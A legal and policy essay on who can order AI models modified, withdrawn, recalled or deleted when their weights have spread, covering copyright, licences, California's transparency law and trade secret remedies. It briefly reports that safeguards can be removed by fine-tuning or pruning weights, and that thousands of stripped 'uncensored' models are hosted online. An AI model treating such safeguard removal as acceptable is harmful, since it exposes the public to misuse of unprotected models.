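# Who can order an AI model changed, recalled or deleted when no one may own its weights

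## Model weights, copies and the kinds of order the law can give

An artificial intelligence model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is, once trained, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The finished weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that the weights do nothing until a separate program, the inference software, carries out the billions of operations for which they supply the formula. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program easily. The weights are the scarce part, and for a leading model they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Anyone who has them, knows the model's architecture (how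 the numbers fit together) and can pay for enough computing power can run the model.

A weights file can be copied from one machine to another. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Every copy is identical to the file it came from, so returning any one of them would not make the others worthless.

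Courts and regulators have long ordered people to repair, hand over or destroy things, mostly on the assumption that the thing is in one place and has an owner. Copies of a model's weights may be in thousands of places, and it is unclear whether anyone owns them, because copyright may well not protect them. Who can order a model changed, withdrawn, recalled or destroyed once its weights have spread?

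The answer has to cover altered copies as well as exact ones. Fine-tuning means training existing weights further, often on a fairly small set of examples, and the resulting new file keeps most of what the first model had learned. People fine-tune models to draft contracts or to handle a neglected language. They also do it to remove safeguards, which takes little effort. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning 3% of a model's weights was enough, with no further training. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the safeguards. A downstream copy is any copy, altered or not, that someone other than the developer holds. The term does not cover a model that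 only imitates another model's answers. Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca by training Meta's Llama weights on answers collected from an OpenAI model. Alpaca is a fine-tuned version of Llama, but it contains none of OpenAI's weights, so an order about copies of the OpenAI model would not cover it.

### Four situations

A hosted model runs on machines that its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights never leave the company's servers. A customer who pays to fine-tune a hosted model can use the altered version but does not receive its weights. One order to the developer can therefore cut off every user, as happened in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours.

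Weights can also leak, meaning that they spread outside the developer's control without its consent, whether through a burglar, a disloyal employee or a careless partner. There is little public record of leaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the research by an international group of experts, the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 reportedly leaked before Meta published it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. After a leak, the developer still exists, has its own copy and has good reason to help recover the others.

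The developer of an open-weight model deliberately publishes the weights for download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, so the admission does not come from opponents of openness. The developer also cannot see who runs a copy or for what purpose. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

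Some people use an open-weight model without ever downloading it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes companies that run open models on their own computers and sell access to them. Although this looks like a hosted model to the customer, it is legally a downstream copy held by a firm that the developer may have no control over.

The hardest case is the abandoned model, whose developer has ceased to exist while copies remain in use. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building search systems from fully open models, notes that when a developer merely stops publishing new versions, an organisation can keep using the version it has and train it further, but cannot rebuild the model from the start without the original data and training recipe. Once the developer itself is gone, no one is left who has a duty to issue repairs or who could carry out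 an order addressed to it.

### Owning a model, holding it and answering for it

A model can be someone's in at least three senses, which people often treat as one. Ownership is a legal right that holds even against people who have made no agreement with the owner. Possession means having a copy or controlling the machine that stores it. A person is answerable for a model when a regulator can impose duties on them because of their role, such as developing the model or putting it to use.

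Possession, control and ownership are often separate. A thief possesses weights without owning them. A company that runs its model on rented computers controls the file while another company owns the disks. Henderson and Lemley begin by asking whether someone who does not own a thing can still restrict what others do with it after handing it over, and they answer that it's complicated. A contract may give a developer some of the rights that ownership would, but it binds at most the people who dealt with the developer, and a file passes easily to people who did not.

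Who must answer for a model depends least of all on who owns it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". It defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority. Neither definition mentions a property right. California's frontier AI statute of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), likewise places its duties on whoever trained, or began to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If someone takes the weights of such a model and death or injury results, the developer, whether or not it owns the weights, must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives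 are in imminent danger.

Rules that assign duties by role also leave gaps. The European definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who runs a model stripped of its safeguards on a home computer therefore has full possession of it but no duties as a deployer.

### What an order can require

Modification means changing the model, or the filters and other software around it, so that it behaves differently. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall retrieves or disables what people already have, and deletion destroys the weights. These terms are easy to apply to a hosted model, but carrying out the same orders on a file stored on other people's machines requires quite different physical acts.

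| Order | Hosted model | Downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | The developer changes the weights or filters on its servers, and every user has the new version at once | The developer publishes a new version; each holder decides whether to install it, and the old file still runs |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops answering requests | The developer and the hosting sites stop offering the download; existing copies stay where they are |
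| Recall | Much the same as withdrawal, since users hold nothing they could return | Someone must find each holder, who must then disable or erase the copy |
| Deletion | The developer erases the weights from servers, backups and saved earlier versions | Every holder erases every copy, fine-tuned versions and backups included |

The European definition of recall shows how far the word has already moved from lorries taking goods back to a factory. Under the EU AI Act, recall covers measures aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, but also measures aimed at taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a file only the second half matters, because a holder who "returns" weights by sending them back still has them. (The Act defines both recall and withdrawal for AI systems, meaning the products built on models, and not for general-purpose models as such.)

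A recall can leave the product with its owner. When the US vehicle safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over a steering feature, the company fixed the cars by sending them new software over the air. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt machines, gives this as an example of an established public power adapting to software. The precedent is encouraging for hosted models but a poor one for downloaded weights. Tesla could comply because it had kept a channel to each car. A weights file has no such channel, and a holder can run it on a machine that never connects to the internet.

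Deletion is also hard for an outsider to verify because, as Perez notes, copying a model is quick and further training can make a derived version hard to recognise. Perez examines two American deletion orders over facial recognition, one against the photo-app company Everalbum and one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In both cases, compliance rested on the company's own sworn statement. That may be tolerable for one company under continuing supervision, but it is hard to imagine collecting sworn statements from everyone who has downloaded a popular model.

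### Whom an order can bind

The developer is the obvious party to order because it can be identified and located, and it usually has some money. If the model is hosted, the developer also has the only copies that matter. Once others hold the weights, an order against the developer can govern only the developer's own conduct. The developer can stop offering the file, publish a repair or warn users.

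The next option is an order against intermediaries, the businesses through which other people find, download or run a model, such as hosting sites, search engines and cloud computing companies. Perez illustrates the advantage with the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice required a search engine to remove certain links from searches on a person's name, even where the linked page was lawful. The page stayed online, but the claimant did not have to pursue each publisher. Removing a model from a hosting site has a similar effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a significant barrier for many casual users, but motivated ones can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Removal can also be incomplete on a single site. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model whose label advertised it for "offensive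 cyber", Stokel-Walker reports, but another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still there in November. Cloud companies may be a better target for the largest models because, as Tse and colleagues observe, running them takes substantial computing power and skill.

An order against the holder of a copy targets the person who controls it, but someone must be able to find that person. English courts do not always require the person's name. Perez recounts a 2011 case, *AMP v Persons Unknown*, in which the High Court granted an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) against unidentified people who might spread intimate images from a lost phone. The order could restrain further copying but could not undo what had already happened.

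The remaining option is to direct the order at the object itself. American forfeiture suits do this by naming the seized object as the defendant. A ban can come close by describing an object and forbidding everyone to use it. In March 2019, for example, the US aviation regulator barred all flights of the Boeing 737 MAX by American operators and in American airspace, whoever owned the aircraft. But an airliner, which is large and has a registration number, is easier to find than a copy of a model's weights. Seizing a disk takes only one copy, and a ban on the weights everywhere still depends on finding people and making them obey.

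### Five questions to ask of any power

The powers that might apply to a model whose copies are spread out come from largely unrelated fields of law, but they can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who may use the power: a regulator, the developer, an injured person, or only someone with a property right?
2. What must that person or body show, and to whom?
3. Whom does the resulting order bind?
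4. What can it require: modification, withdrawal, recall, deletion, or something less?
5. Does any of this depend on someone owning the weights?

Perez's own scheme for stopping machines addresses many of the same questions. It covers what interruption is technically possible, who has authority to order it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. It leaves out ownership, which is reasonable because escalators and trains clearly have owners.

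Some evidence suggests that legal authority matters in practice. Perez had two AI models independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that proved relevant, about 80% involved a system that nothing had stopped. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and social harms, while technical means were mostly what was missing for physical harms. This finding about what was missing deserves less weight than the 80% figure, because the two coders agreed on only about 60% of incidents when judging whether a stop had been feasible, and because the incidents concern AI systems of every kind, few of which may have involved escaped weights.

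The evidence an authority needs varies just as widely. The 737 MAX order came within days of a second crash and rested on preliminary evidence, before any finding of cause. When the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010, a federal court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction applied only to the first. Evidence about one copy of a model's weights applies to every exact copy, but someone who holds a fine-tuned version can argue, as the drillers did, that the danger lies in somebody else's.

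The third question is harder to answer across borders, because a file can stay available in any country where no order applies. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that European data protection law does not require worldwide removal.

Legal powers over a model differ in how far they depend on someone owning it. A licensor can enforce a copyright licence only if copyright protects the file or, failing that, the person using it is bound by a contract. A regulator acting against a provider under European law has to establish who developed the model and placed it on the market, but doesn't have to decide whether anyone owns it.

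## Whether anyone owns the weights, and what a licence is worth if no one does

Developers who publish a model usually attach a licence. In copyright law, a licence is the owner's permission to copy, change or pass on a work when copyright would otherwise forbid it, and the owner can sue anyone who goes beyond that permission. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence gives permission that nobody needed. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, found no US decision by mid-2026 that squarely established copyright in weights, and considers them unlikely to qualify.

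### The argument against copyright

American copyright protects only what a human being has created. In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his image-generating program as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to the model itself as well as its output. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic procedure involving a good deal of chance sets the billions of individual weights. The Copyright Office has compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer has about as little control over individual weights as a prompter has over the output, or less.

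*Thaler* decides less than this. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine was the author, and the appeals court declined to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. A model developer would make roughly the same argument.

A second obstacle is *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical list of subscribers. Nobody creates a fact by recording it, and a collection of facts qualifies for copyright only if someone selected or arranged them with at least a little creativity. The Court also held that effort alone does not earn protection. This weakens developers' most obvious argument for copyright in weights, which is that they were very expensive to compute.

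Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act also withholds protection from any process, system or method of operation, however it is written down. Weights look like a method of operation because they direct a computation. Courts have relied on this principle to deny protection to a programming language and to parts of programs dictated by their function. Henderson and Lemley admit that the precedents do not fit perfectly. In most of them, the defendant copied an interface or some other working part and wrote the rest from scratch, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file.

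### The best case for protection

A developer claiming copyright in a model's weights might begin by citing *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). In that case the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because, although a camera made the image, the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the light. Developers similarly choose which texts to include and in what proportions, what to reward, and how the finished model should address people. Some of these choices are plainly expressive. Henderson and Lemley, for example, mention researchers who trained models to express a particular political viewpoint.

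A developer's creative choices are hard to trace in the weights file. Sarony could see in the print the pose he had arranged, but no developer can point to the numbers that reflect its taste in training data. The exceptions are the small edits that researchers can now make to particular behaviours. The Copyright Office asks whether a person "actually formed" the expressive elements of a work, and most of a weights file fails that test.

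Object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes, is a closer comparison. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copyright protects object code even though people cannot read it. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used in a computer, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result, and one could fairly easily describe weights that way. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code comes from something a programmer wrote. A compiler only translates the programmer's readable code into object code, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written text.

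I take that reply to be right about authorship, though

 it leaves the argument from function no stronger. Object code is as functional as anything can be, and courts protect it all the same.

A developer might also try to claim copyright in the weights through the training data. A hand-picked dataset might carry a thin copyright in the selection, and the developer could call the weights a version of it. Most large datasets, however, are scraped from the web and filtered automatically. Even a protected dataset would help only if the weights were substantially similar to it, which they rarely are. Henderson and Lemley also imagine a developer that deliberately makes a model memorise texts the developer owns, so that copying the model copies the texts. They doubt that any company would argue this in court, because it would concede what authors suing over training have been saying about their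 own books.

### Facts or working parts

People who deny copyright in weights sometimes call them facts and sometimes call them functional artefacts. The two descriptions lead to different places.

The view that weights are facts has some merit, because training extracts statistical regularities from data, and one might regard the weights as measurements of those regularities, which the developer discovers rather than invents. But repeating a measurement should give much the same result, whereas training the same architecture on the same data from a different random start produces different numbers and a model that may be about as good. No single weight is true or false of anything outside the file. It is a fact that a given weight in a given model has the value 0.1, but in the same sense it is a fact that a given novel opens with a given word.

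Weights are better described as functional than as facts, since they exist to make a machine behave in a certain way, but the argument from function can be taken too far. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post on the European position, treats function as the hardest obstacle to copyright, because each weight is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number. The post relies on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that expression is not original where its technical function dictates it. Yet function does not dictate one particular set of numbers. Within a layer of a neural network, one can usually reorder the artificial neurons, along with their connections, and get a different file that does exactly the same thing. Many alternatives exist, but no person chose among them. The lack of a human author is therefore the strongest ground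 for denying copyright, and the label "facts" is the weakest.

Whether weights count as facts or as a method of operation affects a developer's rights. If they were facts, an original human selection or arrangement could still earn a thin copyright, which is most useful against someone who copies the whole work verbatim, as a downloader does. If they are a method of operation, they get no copyright, however much human care went into making them. The classification may also affect contracts, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims over the kind of material copyright deals with, even when that material is unprotected. In 2004 a federal appeals court held in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* that ideas are not that kind of material, so a state-law claim for taking them survives. Henderson and Lemley regard *Dunlap* as a mistake. A court that followed it might leave a developer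 with more rights over weights because they are so unlike the works copyright covers, such as books.

### The British rule on works without an author

A British provision from 1988 seems to fit this problem. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, when a computer generates a literary or artistic work that has no human author, the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years. Chambers notes that American law has no equivalent.

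A model developer makes extensive arrangements when it hires staff, gathers data and pays for computers. A weights file might also count as a literary work, since the British definition includes tables and computer programs. But a literary work must also be original, and British courts now take that to mean the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work could meet that test when the rule about arrangements applies only to works without an author.

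Very little case law helps. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), which concerned the on-screen images in an arcade pool game, the High Court treated the programmer rather than the player as the person who had made the arrangements. That favours developers over users but does not resolve the puzzle about originality. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule. A developer suing in London would have a respectable argument under section 9(3), but it would be unwise to rely on it for a recall. A judgment in the developer's favour would also apply only to British copyright.

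### Patents, databases and digital property

A patent would help a developer pursue stray copies because it binds even people who never agreed to it or knew it existed, but bare numbers cannot be patented. Chambers cites *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging*, in which the appeals court that hears American patent cases found that a collection of data fell into none of the categories that patent law covers. A developer could instead patent a training technique or a way of running a model. The same court has held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough for a patent, while the Patent Office has recently become more receptive to claims for inventions that improve how the model or the computer works.

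If a developer holds such a patent and its model leaks, anyone in the United States who runs the model by the patented method infringes the patent, and a court may order them to stop. But the order would cover only the method, so someone who could run the same weights another way would escape it. Patenting also requires the developer to publish how the invention works, which conflicts with the secrecy that developers more often rely on. A developer that publishes weights under the popular Apache licence gives every user a patent licence as well as a copyright licence.

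Europe, unlike the United States, gives the maker of a database a separate right to forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of it, provided the maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Wolters Kluwer argues for applying this right to weights. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent materials, arranged systematically and individually accessible. The Court of Justice has read this definition broadly enough to include a topographical map. It has also said that the value of extracted material should be judged by its worth to anyone interested in it, not only to a typical user, and people obviously value weights.

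People value the weights as a whole file. Nobody can learn anything from a single weight taken from a model, whereas a walker can still use a single point taken from a map to find something. It is therefore doubtful that the weights are independent materials.

The investment test is harder to meet. The Court has held that money spent creating data does not count; the maker must have spent it on finding and collecting data that already existed. Training seems to create the weights. The post argues that the weights represent information that was already in the training data, or that, being only numbers, they existed before training. The second argument cannot be right, because it would make all newly created figures count as existing data and so erase the Court's distinction. The first is more plausible, but a court would still have to treat months of computation as collecting data rather than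 creating it.

If the argument succeeded, the right would last 15 years and bind even people who never agreed to a licence. A substantial new investment can start the term again, and the right could cover a fine-tuned version that kept a substantial part of the original. But only makers based in the EU can hold it, so it might help the French developer Mistral and would do little for Meta or Alibaba.

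English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things that a person can physically possess, and rights, such as debts, that a person can enforce only by legal action. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law that December, provides that a thing can attract property rights even if it belongs to neither kind, but leaves the courts to decide which things qualify.

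Weights are a poor candidate for property. The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the reform, mainly had crypto-tokens in mind, and it looked for things that one person can't use while another is using them. Alice no longer has a bitcoin after she transfers it to Bob, but if Bob copies her weights, they both have them. The Commission thought that ordinary digital files generally fail the test for this reason. The developer does own its disks and can sue someone who steals them.

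### What a licence can do without copyright

Henderson and Lemley examine what happens to a model licence when there is no copyright behind it. An ordinary open-source licence has force because a user who breaks a condition loses permission to copy and becomes an infringer. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court enforced an open-source licence on that basis. If no copyright exists, the user needs no permission, and someone who ignores the conditions is in the same position as someone who never saw them.

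A developer that doesn't own the weights can still rely on contract. American courts usually need only reasonable notice and some act of acceptance to treat website terms as an agreement. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image models, have required people to click to accept their terms before downloading from the official source. But other sites offer the same weights without requiring agreement, and people regularly post copies with the terms changed or missing.

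The next issue is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about how this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc under terms that forbade commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms, even assuming that no copyright protected the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright binds everyone. A developer with uncopyrightable weights is in a very similar position to the company, and several other appeals courts follow *ProCD*.

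In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was seeking control over copying. A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in 2024, when the social network X sued a company called Bright Data for collecting public posts. He held that X's terms would create a "private copyright system" at odds with the one Congress enacted. Judge Alsup distinguished a contract negotiated by two sophisticated businesses from terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users. A developer that gives its weights to one corporate partner under a signed agreement therefore has a better claim than one relying on terms that users accept with a click.

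Henderson and Lemley also expect the purpose of a licence term to matter. They think courts are most likely to strike down bans on building a competing model, which come closest to a private copyright and may also violate competition law. Bans on fraud or impersonation are more likely to survive because they address harm rather than copying. A promise to delete the weights on demand would be hard to classify, because it could serve public safety but also gives the licensor control over who may keep a copy, which is close to what copyright provides.

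This part of the argument rests on American law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that European database law does not stop a website's owner from restricting by contract the use of a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. A European developer may therefore be freer to restrict by contract how its own customers use the weights.

A developer also has little power over people who never agreed to its licence. This limit does the most damage to any attempt at recall, because it applies even where the contract is valid. Suppose one person downloads a model from Meta, accepts the terms and reposts the weights without them. A second person who downloads the repost has promised Meta nothing. Meta might sue the first person for breach, but an open-weight licence normally allows sharing, and it would be difficult to prove a financial loss when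 the model was free. American courts have occasionally enforced restrictions against later holders of a particular object or copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would do so where the developer has no property for the restriction to attach to.

Federal laws against hacking and bypassing technical locks add little to a developer's claims. Someone who breaks into a developer's computers commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Act punishes the intrusion and does not reach people who later obtain the file. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it has not covered people who misuse information they were allowed to access, so removing the safeguards from a lawfully downloaded model is not hacking. Federal law also forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards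 does not count as circumvention.

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use. Cost may be part of the reason. Another reason, they suggest, is that companies that train on other people's websites have little wish to strengthen website terms. They think some terms could be enforced against a user who really agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. Even then, the developer would have a claim against only one user at a time.

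### Licences that give away the power to revoke

Many developers have given up even the claims that copyright would allow them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found that 307 had permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a work on very light conditions.

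| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 223 | 44.6% |
| MIT | 63 | 12.6% |
| Other permissive licences | 21 | 4.2% |
| Custom licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

The few remaining models carry other licences, some of them partly restrictive. Each upload is a separate entry in the sample, so one developer can appear many times. Alibaba's Qwen family makes up 19.2% of it.

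The copyright permission in the Apache licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. Only the patent permission can end early, if the user sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. A developer can publish its next version on stricter terms, but everyone who has the old one may keep, alter and share it. The MIT licence does not mention revocation, and some American lawyers argue that a permission given for free can be withdrawn at will. A court would probably hesitate to apply that argument to people who had built products on the model, and the court in *Jacobsen* recognised that open licensing also benefits the licensor.

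Businesses like permissive licences because they want assurance that the developer of a model they build on cannot later withdraw permission to use it. The same assurance also protects users whom the developer wants to stop.

A developer also cannot easily use a separate policy to restrict a model released under a permissive licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but most Qwen models carry the Apache licence. Chae and colleagues found that neither the licence nor the descriptions posted with the models mention the policy, and they argue that Apache's broad grant of rights leaves no legal room for limits on use.

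Custom licences give developers more control on paper. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets the company terminate it if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which came with early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model. Developers have no technical means of enforcing these terms once the file is on someone else's computer, and the terms face the same legal objections as any licence over unowned weights. The 75 models without an explicit licence are the most restricted in the sample if copyright protects weights, because nobody has permission to copy them, but they are as free as the rest if it does not.

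### California's duty to act against licensees

California tried to use private licences to enforce a public rule. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 required large providers of generative AI to put a hidden record of origin in the images, video and audio their systems produced. AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024) reproduces the original wording, under which a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

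That revocation duty was in force for less than two months and is no longer law. A 2025 amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed the Act's start from 1 January 2026 to August of that year. The National Law Review gives the date as 2 August and the penalty for providers, as it then stood, as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. On 30 September 2026 the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 replaced revocation with notice, repair and reporting.

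The text published by CalMatters (2026) gives a provider 72 hours to terminate an identifiable licensee's authorisation or send it a notice, once the provider knows that the licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies. A licensee that receives the notice has 96 hours to make the system comply again, or to stop using it and making it available, including any copies and modified versions. The licensee must report what it has done. If it takes neither step, or fails to report, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

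The change removes a contradiction. Under the 2024 wording, a developer that had released an image model under the Apache licence might have had to revoke a licence it had declared irrevocable. It can now send a notice instead. The notice is also stronger where copyright is doubtful, because the statute itself imposes the duty to repair or stop, whereas a provider that only terminates the licence must rely on whatever rights the licence gave it. A holder might still object that nobody can be a licensee of weights that nobody owns. A court would more likely read "licensee" in its everyday sense, as someone who took the system under a licence, than let the provision fail for most of the models it was meant to cover.

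SB 1000 also covers more developers. The old Act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster confirms that SB 1000 removes that threshold, so anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California may be a provider. Someone who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result could be both a licensee of the original developer and a provider.

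The law is hard to apply to weights that have already spread, because the provider may not know who has them or how they are being used. The provider has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees, and it need not act against someone it cannot identify, so an anonymous user with a reposted copy is unlikely to receive a notice. A thief who took leaked weights never had a licence. Even a licensee who obeys a notice may keep the file, because the law requires it only to repair the system or stop using it and offering it to others. The provider's duty to act also covers only the marking of images, video and audio, so this law does not require a developer to do anything when it learns that a licensee has stripped the safeguards from a text model.

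## Trade secret remedies before and after publication

Someone who steals a model's weights has not agreed to any licence, so a developer without copyright needs another claim, most obviously under trade secret law. That law protects information that is valuable because other people do not have it, as long as its holder tries to keep it secret, and it does not require a human author. It probably gives a developer the best private claim over weights that have leaked but not yet spread, but the claim weakens quickly once the weights are public.

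### Secrecy in place of authorship

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets victims of trade secret theft sue in American federal courts. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers "all forms and types" of scientific, technical and business information, including formulas, methods and codes, however they are stored. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

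The weights of a leading hosted model are valuable in this sense, since a rival that obtained them would save the cost of training. The objections to copyright do not apply here, because although weights may be purely functional and an automatic process may have set every one of them, they are still information that a rival lacks. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which sets common rules on trade secrets, suits them even better. It treats information as secret if specialists do not generally know it "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A model can therefore be a secret even if its architecture and the sources of its training data are common knowledge. Britain wrote the directive into its own law in 2018 and kept those rules after leaving the EU.

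An open-weight model stops being a secret when its developer releases it. A company that privately fine-tunes such a model may still have a secret in its own version.

What counts as reasonable measures depends on the circumstances. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists the precautions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described when it sued OpenAI. xAI limited access to a small group, required a second proof of identity for cloud storage, watched for unusual downloads and had departing staff certify that they had returned or deleted its material. A theft does not in itself show that such precautions were unreasonable, but a developer that passed its weights to partners without confidentiality terms would struggle to show that its measures were reasonable.

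The American statute gives the claim to the secret's "owner", defined as whoever has rightful title to the secret or a licence in it. A developer can have either without owning the weights as a copyrighted work. The directive uses the term "holder" instead, meaning whoever lawfully controls the secret.

Neither law gives the developer a monopoly on the information. Anyone may work it out independently or by reverse engineering (studying a product to discover how it works). Nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance, but this freedom helps people who study a hosted model's answers and train an imitation, unless they have agreed not to.

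### What the developer must prove

The developer must prove misappropriation as well as the existence of the secret. Section 1839 defines misappropriation as wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Improper means include theft, bribery, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. A person who used none of these is still liable for acquiring the secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained it improperly.

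An engineer who copies a model's weights and sells them to a start-up breaks a duty to the developer. The start-up is liable if it knew, or should have known, where the weights came from. If it runs them on a rented server, the server company may know nothing about the theft. Once the developer sends that company convincing evidence, it has reason to know, and it takes a legal risk if it keeps using or disclosing the weights. Trade secret law can apply to both companies even though neither promised the developer anything, which a licence could not do.

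The claim must concern a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement a commercial model easily meets. The developer must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, only an owner of the trade secret can bring a private claim. European courts likewise require an applicant to show that it holds the secret. Trade secret law has this restriction because it protects the advantage of knowing something that competitors do not. A fraud victim whose attacker used a leaked model has not lost that advantage, so the victim cannot use trade secret law to have the copies erased.

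The restriction also leaves the decision to sue with a company whose interests may differ from the public's. A developer might accept money and let the other side keep a dangerous model. If the developer has dissolved, someone who acquired its trade secrets might be able to sue, but only if the weights are still secret and someone has kept protecting them.

### American injunctions and seizures

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal court can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and order "affirmative actions" to protect the secret. The Act does not mention deletion, but that phrase would cover an order to erase copies, hand over disks and name everyone who received the file. The court cannot bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know.

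In exceptional cases, where an injunction would be unfair, the court can instead let the defendant continue using the secret in return for a royalty. This may be sensible in a commercial dispute, but if the model is dangerous in the defendant's hands, the danger remains. The developer can also recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains. For wilful and malicious misappropriation, the court can add up to twice that amount. These awards are of little use if the thief is anonymous or too poor to pay.

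The Act's most forceful remedy is seizure without notice to the defendant. It is meant for people who would hide or destroy the material if they knew a court was about to act. The developer must show, among other things, that:

- an ordinary injunction would fail because the defendant would evade or disobey it;
- immediate and irreparable harm will follow without the seizure;
- the defendant probably obtained the secret by improper means, or conspired to do so;
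- the defendant actually has the secret and the property to be seized, whose location the developer must identify as far as is reasonable.

Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the developer may not take part. The court holds the seized material and must keep any disk offline until a hearing, normally held within seven days. The developer must put up security in case the seizure proves wrongful.

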